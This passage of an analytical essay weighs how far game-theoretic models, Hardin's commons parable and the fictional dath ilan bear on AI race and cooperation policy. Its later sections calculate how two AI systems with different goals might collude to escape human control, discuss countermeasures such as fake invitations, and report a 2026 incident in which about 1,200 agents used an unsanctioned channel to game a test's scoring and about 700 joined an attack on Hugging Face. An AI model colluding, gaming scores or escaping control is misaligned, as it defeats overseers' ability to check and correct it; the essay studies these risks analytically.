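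### Isolated causes and credible worlds

According to the philosopher Uskali Mäki, as Sugden reports his account, a model's result might carry over to the real world because a good model isolates a real cause, much as a laboratory experiment does. The experimenter shuts out other influences to observe one cause, while the modeller assumes them away. A model can leave out nearly everything and still describe one aspect of reality correctly, provided that its assumptions about the isolated cause are true. An engineer, for example, can test a new design on paper because she already knows the general theory of structures like it.

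Sugden doubts that Schelling isolated anything in this sense. He asks what anyone would have to seal off to turn a real city such as Norwich into a checkerboard. Even without the traffic, the rents and the river, the streets wouldn't form a grid of identical squares, so Schelling's grid is an invention. Sugden later read Mäki as using "isolation" in a weaker sense, which might reduce the force of this objection.

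Isolation has another difficulty, which matters more for treaties. Knowing what a cause does alone helps to predict what it will do alongside others only if causes combine in a simple way. The forces of two tugs pulling a ship do, so anyone who knows the force of each can add them. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that causes in society always combine like this, but Sugden finds his argument for it quite inadequate. Inspections are a likely counterexample. A report of a small violation could save a treaty if both presidents want to keep it, because they can fix the problem before it grows, but the same report could end the treaty if one of them is looking for an excuse to leave. Inspection may therefore have no separate effect that could be measured in a model and then applied to a real treaty.

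Sugden argues that a model deserves more trust the more easily it could have been real. Someone who has found segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit will expect to find it in Cleveland, because similar forces are probably at work there. Sugden sees Schelling's checkerboard as another city on the list, though an imaginary one. He calls such a model a credible world and compares it to a realistic novel, whose readers accept that the hero is invented but object if he acts out of character.

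Credibility, in this sense, requires assumptions that are consistent with each other and with what people know about causes. If the characters in a model are brilliant in one part and dim in the next, someone has probably rigged it. Many stories about AI treaties would fail for this kind of inconsistency alone. For example, a story might have Chinese officials who are cunning enough to hide a data centre from satellites but never wonder whether the Americans have hidden one too.

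The philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene, in *Sugden on Economic Models*, objects to grouping imaginary cities with real ones like Baltimore. Inferring from some members of a group to others is safe when they form a natural kind, as samples of a pure metal do. Real cities and model cities don't form one, since a model can at best represent the causes at work in a real city. He therefore considers the step from model to world a risky guess at an explanation. For example, if a city is segregated and mild preferences would produce segregation, then perhaps mild preferences are responsible. But if discriminatory laws would produce it too, the same reasoning supports blaming the laws. Both explanations may be credible, so choosing between them requires evidence from the city itself, such as whether it ever had such laws.

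This objection is strong, and it applies directly to AI. Real labs are racing, as they would in a prisoner's dilemma, but they would also race if each merely doubted that the other would slow down. Both models are credible, and making either one more lifelike won't show which is right. Seeing whether a lab keeps racing when it knows its rival has stopped would be evidence for one or the other.

### Valid inside, valid outside

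Experimenters describe this problem with two terms that go back to a 1957 paper by the psychologist Donald Campbell. An experiment has internal validity if its result is correct for the people and conditions in the experiment, and external validity if the result also holds elsewhere.

In the 1980s, Tennessee randomly assigned pupils to small or ordinary classes, and those in the small classes did better in tests. Because the assignment was random, the smaller classes were very probably the reason. In 1996, California began to cut class sizes across the whole state, but it didn't get the clear gains that Tennessee had. It suddenly needed thousands more teachers and classrooms, so schools hired many teachers who weren't fully qualified and took over rooms meant for other uses. The result held in Tennessee, but California's programme was so large that it changed the conditions on which the result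 depended.

Sartori (2023), in *Putting the ‘Experiment’ back into the ‘Thought Experiment’*, describes two more failures. A programme in northern India taught mothers about nutrition, with promising results for their children. It failed in Bangladesh because it relied on mothers choosing the food, and mothers-in-law there had more control over the shopping. The drug benoxaprofen did well in randomised trials on people of many ages, few of whom were old. The patients who later took it were mostly old, and side effects that had been negligible in the trials were significant among them.

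A story about an invented treaty can mislead by including a condition the real world lacks or by omitting one it has. Two AI companies in the story may find it easy to inspect each other because their engineers once worked together, which few American and Chinese engineers have. Or the story may leave out elections, which the United States holds every two years.

The philosopher James Wilson applied the distinction to moral thought experiments in 2016. Sartori finds Wilson's account imprecise and develops the distinction for scientific thought experiments, starting with Galileo's. Galileo imagined a ball rolling down one side of a V-shaped cavity and up the other. Without friction, the ball climbs to the height it started from, however gentle the second slope. If the second side is perfectly flat, the ball never regains that height, so it rolls forever. This conclusion is correct for the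 imaginary ball, although every real ball stops.

For Sartori, a result is internally valid if the description of the case states it or if it follows from the rules that govern the case. He compares this to a game of make-believe, where some things are true because the players agreed on them and others because they follow from what was agreed. Lehtinen (2024), in *Imagination and fiction in modelling; an epistemic critique*, objects that modellers accept a result only when someone has derived it from explicit assumptions. His objection concerns mathematical models, but it also exposes a weakness in stories. Anyone with enough coins can check Schelling's result, but when a novelist writes that the inspectors found the hidden data centre, readers have no derivation to check, because the novelist's statement is enough to make it true in the novel.

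Sartori defines external validity as accurate representation of a target, the part of the world the case is supposed to be about. Spelling this out takes four steps, which a made-up example may help explain. Two villages share a well. Each can see how many buckets the other draws, and neither takes more than its share.

- The case displays a property: neither village cheats while each can see the other's buckets.
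- A key translates that property, as the key to a map translates blue lines into rivers. Villages become governments, buckets become training runs, and seeing becomes inspection.
- The author attributes the translated property to a target: the United States and China wouldn't exceed a cap on training runs while each could inspect the other.
- The representation is accurate if the target really has that property.

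On this account, the case doesn't have to resemble its target. Galileo's frictionless ball accurately represents real motion once the key turns "rolls for ever" into "would roll for ever if nothing slowed it down". Sartori is therefore more permissive than Sugden, who wants a model world that could have been real. Physicists can safely be permissive because they have well-tested keys and know roughly how much difference friction makes. Nobody has a tested key for translating results about villages into claims about nuclear powers. Writing the key down at least lets others criticise it, and this one has an obvious weak point, because a bucket is visible from across the square while a training run may look much like any other work in a data centre.

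The definition gives no way to check whether the last step succeeds. Sartori acknowledges that the justification lies largely outside the thought experiment. A scientist who wants to apply a finding about memory in mice to humans must compare the brains of the two species or run further experiments, because studying the mice more closely won't show whether the finding carries over. Likewise, someone who believes the story of the well would have to study how real inspectors and governments behave.

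### Changing one assumption at a time

Modellers can do some useful checking without collecting data. In robustness analysis, they change one assumption at a time and see whether the result still holds. Lehtinen describes the aim as finding out which assumptions a result depends on. If Schelling's result depended on square cells, we could infer little from it about a real city such as Norwich. Sugden is confident that triangles or hexagons would give the same result, though he hasn't tried them.

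Other changes do matter. Sugden's claim that segregation emerges from any preference for like neighbours, however weak, looks too strong. If a coin needs only one neighbour of its own kind to be content, then on a randomly filled board with equal numbers of each kind, only about one in 256 coins with eight neighbours will be discontented. Hardly any coins would move, and the board would stay mixed. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright challenges the result differently, arguing that if people always prefer more mixing and don't care whether they are in the majority or the minority, the outcome depends on the layout of the space. Sugden replies that this replaces Schelling's assumption about preferences with a wholly different one, so it can't count against his conjecture. Sugden is right about that, but anyone who wants to apply the conjecture to a city still has to find out which preferences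 the people there have.

An agreement to cap AI training runs illustrates the uses and limits of this kind of analysis. Suppose two governments each get a payoff of 3 a year while both keep the cap. A government that cheats unnoticed gets 4 a year, but once the other notices, both race and get 1 a year forever. Each government values a payoff next year at 90% of the same payoff this year. Keeping the cap is then worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, or 30 in total. Cheating for a year before being caught is worth 4, plus 9 for the years of racing that follow, or 13 in total. A government that expects the other to keep the cap will therefore keep it too. The table changes one assumption at a time.

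| Change | Value of keeping the cap | Value of cheating | Does the cap hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 13 | Yes |
| Cheating pays 6 a year instead of 4 | 30 | 15 | Yes |
| Cheating stays hidden for five years | 30 | 22 | Yes |
| Next year's payoff counts for 60%, not 90% | 7.5 | 5.5 | Yes |
| A one-year lead wins for good, so the cheat gets 4 every year | 30 | 40 | No |

The result holds across the first four rows, which include a bigger temptation, slower inspectors and less patient governments. All four rows assume that a cheat who is caught goes back to racing on equal terms, and the last row drops that assumption. Many people worry about advanced AI precisely because they think a short lead might be decisive. If they are right, the assumption is false, and more variants that share it would add no evidence that the result carries over to the real world.

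The way to use robustness analysis is to find the assumptions that the variants of a model share and then check whether they are true. Someone varying a model of an AI race might try two, five and then twenty developers, but always treat each developer as a single person who never changes her mind. Sugden points out that this kind of reasoning "remains in the world of models". If a result holds in every imaginary city a modeller has tried, she has good reason to expect it in the next imaginary city, but this does not show that it holds in a real one.

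### Models that change colour

Even a careful modeller's result can be misapplied once other people cite it. The finance scholar Paul Pfleiderer (2020), in *Chameleons*, calls a model a chameleon when its assumptions are dubious but people still apply its conclusions to the real economy. A passage quoted in Foss's *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (2014) describes how this happens. An economist, Q, proves that X follows from certain assumptions. Others write "Q shows that X", which is harmless as shorthand, but some of them soon treat X as a plausible claim about the world. When a sceptic objects to the assumptions, they answer that all models have unrealistic assumptions, or that X is "innocent until proven guilty", as Pfleiderer puts it, and must be taken seriously until the data refute it.

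Pfleiderer calls a model that is merely logically correct a bookshelf model, and he has no objection to it as long as nobody uses it to guide policy. A chameleon is a model that supporters use to guide policy, defend as a bookshelf model when a critic challenges it, and return to using afterwards. His examples come from banking, where a model might prove that banks should rely heavily on borrowed money while ignoring almost everything known to matter about banks. The same could happen in AI policy. Suppose a researcher publishes the five-row table above without its last row. At a seminar, she agrees that it is only a toy. The following week, it appears in a briefing for a minister as "research showing that a cap would hold even if cheating went unnoticed for five years".

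Pfleiderer's remedy is to put every model through a "real world filter" before using it, checking whether it leaves out something important or has people doing things that we seriously doubt they can do. In an earlier version of the essay, Pfleiderer (2014) notes that a model can be useful even if its assumptions aren't perfectly true. The economist Paul Krugman, quoted in a post by the Japanese blogger himaginary, *カメレオン* (2014), asks of a model, "Is it realistic enough for what I'm trying to do?" The researcher's table is realistic enough to show why detection matters, but a minister couldn't use it to work out how long a cap would last.

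A filter of this kind depends on the judgement of whoever applies it. Pfleiderer accepts that and compares the filter to the prior probabilities that people bring to any evidence. Nobody would wait for data before dismissing a theory that the height of male actors determines next year's inflation. Reasonable people have different priors, he says, but that doesn't justify taking a model seriously when it ignores factors known to be of primary importance.

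Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, think this gets the order wrong. A model with odd assumptions might still be right, so they say economists should test it rigorously "wherever possible" instead of rejecting it beforehand. Minford's method, indirect inference, runs a model many times on a computer and checks whether the real economy's record looks like something the model could have produced. This is a good reply where such a record exists, because testing guards against dismissing a model merely for its strange assumptions and can also catch a plausible-looking model that is wrong.

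An international halt to advanced AI has no such record to compare with simulated halts, and Minford's method needs more than a handful of events. It may also require leaving some events out. Minford and Xu (2024), in *Indirect Inference*, write of excluding certain periods so as to judge a model on the "normal times" in which it applies, and a halt to advanced AI would be extremely far from normal times. Taking a model of a halt seriously until it fails a test that nobody can run would give it the immunity that Pfleiderer complains about. Stark (2023), in *Pay no attention to the model behind the curtain*, warns that people sometimes use models with little or no scientific connection to their subject just because the models are convenient, customary or familiar.

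Even so, Hatcher and Minford's advice applies to parts of a model when nobody can test the whole. The claim that inspectors would notice a forbidden training run can be tested before there is a treaty. Two friendly governments could hide ten mock runs in ordinary data centres and send in a team to look for them. If the team found only four, that would cast serious doubt on every story that depends on reliable inspection. Finding all ten would be encouraging but not conclusive, since a team that misses about a quarter of all hidden runs would still find all ten about one time in twenty. The people hiding the mock runs would also be less motivated than a government that believed its survival was at stake.

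No exercise of this sort can show whether Beijing or Washington would let the inspectors in. Only the filter can test that assumption, and it can be wrong. In 1988, under a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors moved in next to the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and began checking what came out. Eight years earlier, most people would probably have filtered out any model in which Moscow allowed this.

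## What do parables and toy models of competition show about cooperation over AI?

In 1968 the American biologist Garrett Hardin told a short story about herders sharing a pasture, and other researchers spent the following decades comparing it with real pastures, forests and fisheries. Many arguments about AI races have the same structure as his story, with labs in place of herders.

### Herders who never speak

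In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) asked readers to picture a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps everything it earns but shares the damage from overgrazing with everyone else. Suppose there are ten herders, and an extra cow earns its owner $100 but does $200 of damage, or $20 to each herder. The owner gains $80 overall, so he buys the cow. When all ten do the same, each earns $100 and loses $200. The incentives are the same as in the two-developer payoff table, but with more players.

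Hardin's real subject was population growth, which he wanted society to limit by law. He thought appeals to conscience would fail because people who heed them lose out to people who don't. He recommended private property for things that an owner can fence off. For air and water, he recommended laws and taxes, which he called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2000) recounts in *Reformulating the Commons* that theorists came to see the users of shared resources as trapped, and repeatedly advised outside authorities to impose a solution. Some favoured private ownership and others government control.

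That advice depends on Hardin's herders being unable to talk to each other, count the cows, propose a limit or fine a neighbour who breaks it. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years*, point out that Hardin ruled out communication and cooperation by assumption. He also treated open access and a commons as the same arrangement. Under open access, anyone may use the land, whereas a commons belongs to a group that can keep outsiders off and set terms for its members.

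Hardin's remedy is also odd, because it requires herders who can't agree to limit their cows to agree on a law that does so. Within a country, a government already exists to pass such a law, but Washington and Beijing have no government above them. Someone who applies the parable to AI may therefore conclude that nothing can work. That conclusion would rest on a story in which the herders weren't allowed to negotiate.

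### What happened on real commons

Ostrom, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, studied what users of real commons did. In Nepal, farmers run some irrigation systems and a government agency runs others. Wai Fung Lam compared 150 systems on their physical condition, the water they delivered and the crops they supported, allowing for differences in terrain and size. According to Ostrom, the farmers' systems did significantly better on all three measures, though many were made of mud, stones and trees.

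The grasslands of inner Asia provide the closest thing to a direct test of Hardin's pasture. In the mid-1990s, Mongolian herders still largely moved their animals with the seasons, as nomads there had for centuries. Across the borders, on similar land, the Soviet and Chinese governments had set up state collectives where herders settled permanently. China later divided much of its grassland among private households. Satellite images show worse long-term damage under both of Hardin's remedies, state control and private ownership, than under the old group arrangements, according to the Nobel Prize's *Economic governance*.

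This doesn't make self-government the best answer everywhere. The Nobel Prize summary also mentions Texas and Oklahoma in the 1930s, where failing to privatise oil pools caused enormous waste. Ostrom accepts that some fisheries collapsed much as the conventional theory predicts. She objects to the theory's generality, since it rules out any successful self-organised group.

Hardin's result survives only as a conditional claim that people tend to take too much if they act separately and anonymously, with no way to make rules. Experimenters have reproduced this many times in laboratories. They have also found, as Frischmann and colleagues report, that letting players talk face to face between rounds brings them close to the best joint outcome, even though standard game theory gives no reason why unenforced promises should help. In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) conceded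 that his most serious mistake was leaving out the word "unmanaged". He wrote that a managed commons may work or fail, and that only an unmanaged one is sure to end in ruin.

The villagers Ostrom studied did practise a kind of mutual coercion, by watching one another and punishing cheats, usually lightly at first. Her team found no case of users relying on the rule from the earlier example of a cap on AI training runs, under which one violation ended cooperation for good.

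Whether any of this helps with AI depends on why the villages succeeded. Ostrom lists conditions that make self-government more likely, including reliable and easily obtained signs of the resource's state, users who trust each other and care about the future, and earlier experience of organising. Each user also has to expect the benefit of new rules to outweigh the burdens of negotiating them, adapting to them and policing them. Suppose a government values a cap on training runs at 10 and puts those burdens at 2, 3 and 6. It will refuse, because they total 11. If better inspection technology cuts the burden of policing to 4, the total falls to 9 and the government will sign.

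Governments don't meet several of these conditions. Training runs are hard to observe, and the US and China don't trust each other much. Ostrom also expects users to organise only after they notice serious scarcity. Fishers can watch their catch shrink for years, but the first unmistakable sign that AI developers have gone too far might be a disaster. Her evidence refutes the claim that self-interested parties can never govern themselves without a ruler or private owners, but it is a much weaker reason to expect two nuclear powers to do so.

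### A race in four variables

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model of an AI race that later modellers still use as a point of comparison. It has four main ingredients:

- *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI.
- Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters a lot compared with taking risks.
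- Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
- Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, it doesn't care who wins. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

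Suppose two teams (*n* = 2) are bitter enemies (*e* = 1), μ = 1, and neither knows any team's capability, including its own. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing only its own choice. In this case, each team chooses a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*) = ½. If one team lowers its safety from 0.50 to 0.49, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. A win is worth about 0.5, so the team gains 0.005. But it was already winning half the time, and those wins are now 0.01 less safe, so it also loses 0.005. The gain and loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level.

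The race therefore ends in disaster half the time, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose total safety, it would be 0.5. Like the herders, the teams can see the better outcome but can't reach it, because the model contains no way to make an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues note that coordination might let teams leave the equilibrium.

The table gives the chance of disaster for several cases, worked out from their formulas.

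| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Going from two teams to five usually makes disaster more likely, and so does giving the teams more information. But five teams are safer than two when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, as the last two rows show. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

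The authors found the result about information surprising. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to skimp on safety that an ignorant team lacks. They argue that complete ignorance is less far-fetched than it sounds, because researchers may know their resources well without knowing how hard the problem is.

At most, we can use the model to learn whether a change raises or lowers the risk, and only if the result holds under different assumptions. The percentages don't estimate anything real, because nobody has measured the enmity between OpenAI and Anthropic on a scale from 0 to 1 or knows what μ would be.

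### Which results survive?

Later papers have changed several assumptions, and together they amount to a robustness analysis. In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that limit. In its model, two states each choose either to pause or to race towards superintelligence, and racing carries an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. The harm from a catastrophe, *C*, can be many times the value of winning.

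In an illustration with invented numbers, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −*C*. Equally matched states win equally often if both race or both pause, but a state that races while its rival pauses wins nine times out of ten.

- If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). Pausing is better once *C* is above about 2.
- If the rival races, pausing is worth 0.1 − 0.135*C* and racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15*C*. Pausing is better only once *C* is above about 22.

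Both states race below 2 and pause above 22. In between, each does whatever it expects the other to do, so a joint pause and a race are both stable. Roussel and colleagues call these three worlds Preemption, Safe Harmony and Trust. They add a fourth, Subversion, in which a frontrunner pauses and a weaker rival races to overtake it.

The gap between 2 and 22 arises because pausing alone has little effect. If its rival is racing anyway, a state that pauses lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to 13.5%. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier result, in which the shared catastrophe cancels out of the equilibrium conditions and so doesn't restrain anyone. One would expect this if a country's own choice made no difference to the danger. In the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), it also made little difference in a race to an early finish whether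 a disaster hurt only the careless team or its careful rival as well.

Even if a catastrophe would kill everyone, self-interested states would stop only if they believed their own restraint made it noticeably less likely. Roussel and colleagues cite polls and expert statements as signs that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, but their model depends on how governments see that harm, and a worried public may not change their view.

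*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the prisoner's dilemma behind the case for racing, then disputes its payoffs in prose. It argues that supporters of racing overestimate the prize and ignore how their own racing pushes opponents to race. The second problem resembles that of self-fulfilling talk about races.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If profits would grow by 10% a year with both firms racing, and safety research advances at 60% of top speed, racing adds about four percentage points of annual growth over keeping pace with safety research. The firms are then better off if both keep pace whenever racing brings a constant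 disaster risk of more than about 4% a year, though each may still want to pull ahead of the other. The paper finds that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, that racing and keeping pace are both possible equilibria when it is intermediate, and that keeping pace is the only equilibrium when it is high.

In their model, hiding capabilities makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can conceal its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The 2013 teams choose their safety level once, so news about a rival can only tempt them to lower it. Firms that keep watching each other can respond to a sprint, and knowing this deters them from starting one. Which result applies to AI depends on whether a developer that sees its rival sprinting still has time to respond. If a few months' lead is decisive, the real situation may be closer to the 2013 model. Uncertainty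 about the technology itself can instead discourage racing. Roussel and colleagues find that states race more readily when they are confident that superintelligence is possible, much as the 2013 teams are safest when none of them knows anything.

The other main results are better supported. Roussel and colleagues agree that a smaller prize for winning makes restraint easier. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues have shown that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed, which supports the worry about extra competitors. But all these modellers assume rational players who care about a few payoffs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of papers might suggest.

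In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices moved players ahead faster but raised their own risk of a setback, and nobody knew when the race would end. Falling behind pushed people towards unsafe choices, but the data did not support the planned comparison between risk levels. If real decision-makers respond more to their position in the race than to the size of the danger, a pause that looks rational in a model may not happen. However, the players risked only their own setback in a game, and a president might think harder about a risk of extinction.

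### When the players are machines

Researchers have also had language models play this game. According to the subtitle of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the models showed "extreme policies". If many AI systems tend toward the same choice, they may all race or all cooperate where people would split between the two.

AI systems with different goals might also cooperate against humans. Suppose a company uses two of them to check each other's work. One wants above all to keep a factory running forever, and the other wants to gather data from every telescope. Neither cares about the other's goal, but humans are an obstacle to both. Each has a 5% chance of escaping human control alone, but they have a 40% chance if they work together and would then split the resources they gained equally. If half the resources are worth half as much to each system, the expected value of cooperating is 20% of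 the value of getting all the resources, compared with 5% for acting alone.

AIs with different goals could therefore still form an alliance. Different goals may even make a bargain easier, if one system wants land and the other wants telescopes. The usual obstacle is that either partner could betray the other. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that playing AIs off against each other would stop working once they could reason about each other's code. Two programs might reduce the risk of betrayal by inspecting each other's workings, which human negotiators can't do, or by jointly building a successor that pursues both goals.

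There are good objections. The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that people can make collusion difficult by using many varied systems and controlling what they know about each other. People can also send fake invitations to conspire. If three in four invitations are fake, and answering a fake one gains a system nothing, joining is worth a quarter of 20%, or 5%, which is no better than acting alone. A generous reward for reporting a real invitation could make joining even less attractive. The stronger system might also keep everything after the escape, when no court could enforce the bargain.

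Inspecting code may not help much either. A modern AI system consists largely of billions of numbers, and no human can reliably work out its intentions from them. Another AI may do no better. The whole argument also assumes that the systems have lasting goals of their own that conflict with ours.

Hardin's herders couldn't talk or make agreements. In stories about AI alliances, the machines are often simply assumed to have both abilities, while the humans do nothing. These stories show that a shared obstacle can give systems with different goals a motive to cooperate, but they can't show whether real systems would find each other, believe each other and keep a bargain.

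### What about 1,200 agents did

In 2026, part of the stipulation was observed in practice. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research investigated the July incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked outside companies. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments communicated through an unsanctioned channel. They then worked together for days to get the test's scoring system to accept cheating. METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

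The incident refutes the claims that agents can't coordinate when their developer means to keep them apart, and that they never do so without instructions. It would have been extremely unlikely if either claim were true, whereas someone could have written a story about such agents even if both were. Anyone who relies on separation to keep AI systems from cooperating now has to show that the separation works, because OpenAI's didn't.

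The case for alliances between systems with different goals gets much less support. These agents all came from one company and were trying to do well on the same kind of test. Unlike rivals dividing up the world, they had little to lose by sharing a way to cheat, since one agent's high score didn't lower another's. According to METR, their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, which is very different from planning to overthrow anyone.

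The 1,200 agents are not 1,200 separate pieces of evidence, because they had similar training and read each other's messages. Once some had begun to cooperate, others were more likely to follow. Investigators also looked into the incident because it went badly wrong. To estimate how often isolated agents coordinate, we would need to know how many similar groups could have coordinated but didn't.

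The investigation was also short: three people spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July, according to the report's opening, which beSpacific (2026) reposted under the same title. That was enough time to establish that the agents communicated, but not to find out what they would have done if cooperating had put them at a disadvantage.

Researchers could study that by pairing agents from rival developers inside a secure simulation, making one agent's gain the other's loss, and rewarding either of them for reporting a proposed deal. By varying the reward, they could see how large a reward it took for the agents to stop cooperating. If the agents kept their deals even when betrayal earned them more, that would support the alliance argument in a way the July incident can't.

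## Does an idealized civilization show what ours could do?

Hardin's herders couldn't talk to each other, which made them worse at cooperating than most real people. An idealized civilization errs in the opposite direction. Its author stipulates people or institutions much better than ours, then shows them dealing with a problem we are struggling with. In arguments about AI, a common example is dath ilan, an alternative Earth that Yudkowsky introduced in an April Fools' Day post in 2014 and has since described in several long stories. Its leaders learn generations ahead that advanced AI could destroy them. They halt the technologies that lead to it and have many of their most capable people work in secret on making it safe.

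Some readers conclude that our world is handling AI badly. Others think the story shows that such a response could work, or that we should at least move towards dath ilan's institutions. Someone could accept any one of these conclusions and reject the other two.

### The secret assembly

Dath ilan has about a billion people and one world government, called Governance. *Dath Ilan*, by Yudkowsky and Ravid, gives its average IQ as 143 by Earth's standards, higher than about 998 in every 1,000 people on Earth. The average is that high because the government spent generations paying clever and altruistic people to have more children. Schools teach everyone to reason well, and once a year the population rehearses overthrowing the government.

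The Keepers are an order of people with much more rigorous training in reasoning, who act as a counterweight to Governance. When a scientist in dath ilan thought of nuclear weapons, she told the Keepers before she told the government. *Planecrash*, a novel Yudkowsky wrote with a co-author, gives more detail about their powers. According to *review planecrash*, one Keeper's job is to protect the head of the military. If the politicians order troops to crush all resistance and he refuses, the Keeper can stop the politicians from sacking him or cutting his pay.

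The crucial scene takes place a few generations before the main stories. The highest Keeper calls the Nine Legislators, who lead Governance, to a secret meeting, and then 324 Representatives to an emergency closed session. She tells them that the universe has turned out more dangerous than anyone had hoped, and that Civilization must slow or halt several major technologies and enforce this with far more electronic surveillance than anyone had considered allowing. She also says that about a fifth of the world's smart people, now and in future, should appear to burn out or retire, and then work on a secret project under maximum security. If "smart" meant only the top one in a thousand, that would be 200,000 people in today's dath ilan.

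The Keeper withholds her reasons because she thinks that telling even the Representatives would add to the danger. She kills herself in a way that destroys her brain. Dath ilan freezes its dead in the hope of reviving them, so she has given up her chance of coming back. The Representatives know that rewarding such a gesture would encourage future leaders to copy it, but they adopt her plan anyway.

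Citizens see only traces of all this. Keltham, the protagonist of *Planecrash*, who comes from dath ilan, remembers Keepers betting against a plan to teach children more computer science. They bet in a prediction market, where people trade on what will happen. The only reason the public ever learned was that people would later vote that the plan had been a bad idea. Projects that Keepers bet against mostly don't go ahead, and Keltham realises that corrupt Keepers could steer all of Civilization this way.

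### Yudkowsky, his characters and his readers

Some statements about dath ilan are a narrator's guesses and others are reported as fact, but people often quote them as though they had the same standing. In the 2014 post, the narrator claims to be an average man from dath ilan who woke up in Yudkowsky's body. He never heard anyone at home discuss dangerous AI, and he guesses from this that the serious people had decided to keep quiet. The secret assembly comes from a later story, whose narrator reports it as fact.

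The famous 97% forecast is a reader's inference from a remark that wasn't about AI. The character Keltham mentions that markets open to Keepers give a 97% chance that the frozen dead will live again. The reader inferred that dath ilan must have at least a 97% chance of solving alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, because nobody would revive the dead if a misaligned AI had killed everyone. The reader put this to Yudkowsky and reported that he seemed to agree.

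Other readers pointed out that the dead might come back without any aligned AI, if dath ilan avoided building a dangerous one and learned to repair brains some other way. Suppose dath ilan had a 70% chance of solving alignment, which would make revival certain, and a 90% chance of reviving the dead some other way if it didn't. The total chance of revival would be 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9, which is also 97%.

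On either reading, the number is not evidence about how difficult alignment is. Keltham thinks the Keepers could make thirty such forecasts and be wrong once. A real forecaster who claimed this could show us thirty past forecasts, but Yudkowsky invented the Keepers and decides how accurate their record is.

Outside fiction, Yudkowsky has been far gloomier. In a 2023 interview he said that nobody would solve alignment within a few years, and he put his hopes in something like making humans more intelligent. His advice to real governments also differs from the Keeper's, so it would be a mistake to treat the secret assembly as his plan for Earth. That same year he publicly called for international limits on large training runs and for governments to track advanced chips. In April 2026 he published an essay called *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

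### Does dath ilan show that we are doing badly?

*Don't sleep on Coordination Takeoffs* contrasts our world with dath ilan, a fictional idealized civilization. The essay argues that anyone who reads enough about business and international affairs, and then about dath ilan, will see that "Moloch cultists" run our world. Moloch is a nickname for competition that leaves everyone worse off, and the cultists are people who have given up on escaping it and look after their careers instead.

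The argument is that dath ilan faced the same danger as we do, responded well, and responded better than we have, so we are at fault. The argument stipulates the first two premises, and its conclusion follows only if the difference between the two worlds comes from choices that we could have made. A school whose pupils have an average IQ of 143 will get better results than the one down the road, even if its teachers are no better. One reader had seen dath ilan as a picture of how Earth might be if things had gone a little differently, and was sad to learn about its inhabitants' IQs. Another was reminded of Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, which a joke summary describes as a recipe for a perfect revolution that begins with living on the Moon and discovering an omnipresent sentient computer.

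Intelligence may not be what makes the difference. One critic imagined much cleverer officials at the US Food and Drug Administration facing much cleverer drug companies. The officials would catch more errors, the companies would hide their errors better, and patients might be no better off. Similarly, in the payoff table for two AI developers, racing is the better choice however intelligent the players are. Another reader replied that citizens who understood such traps would get rid of most of them. That's plausible for some traps, since clever people can design better agreements, but someone still has to explain how they would do it. Several of Yudkowsky's answers about dath ilan amounted to saying that its people are good at coordination, and one reader complained that this describes the result without saying how anyone achieved it.

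The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen would question whether this argument needs dath ilan. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he argues that identifying a perfectly just society is neither necessary nor sufficient for ranking the options in front of us. Knowing that Everest is the highest mountain doesn't help anyone compare two lower ones. A government choosing between mandatory inspections of AI labs and voluntary reports can compare how often each would catch a dangerous model, and knowing that dath ilan is better than both in every way wouldn't help it choose.

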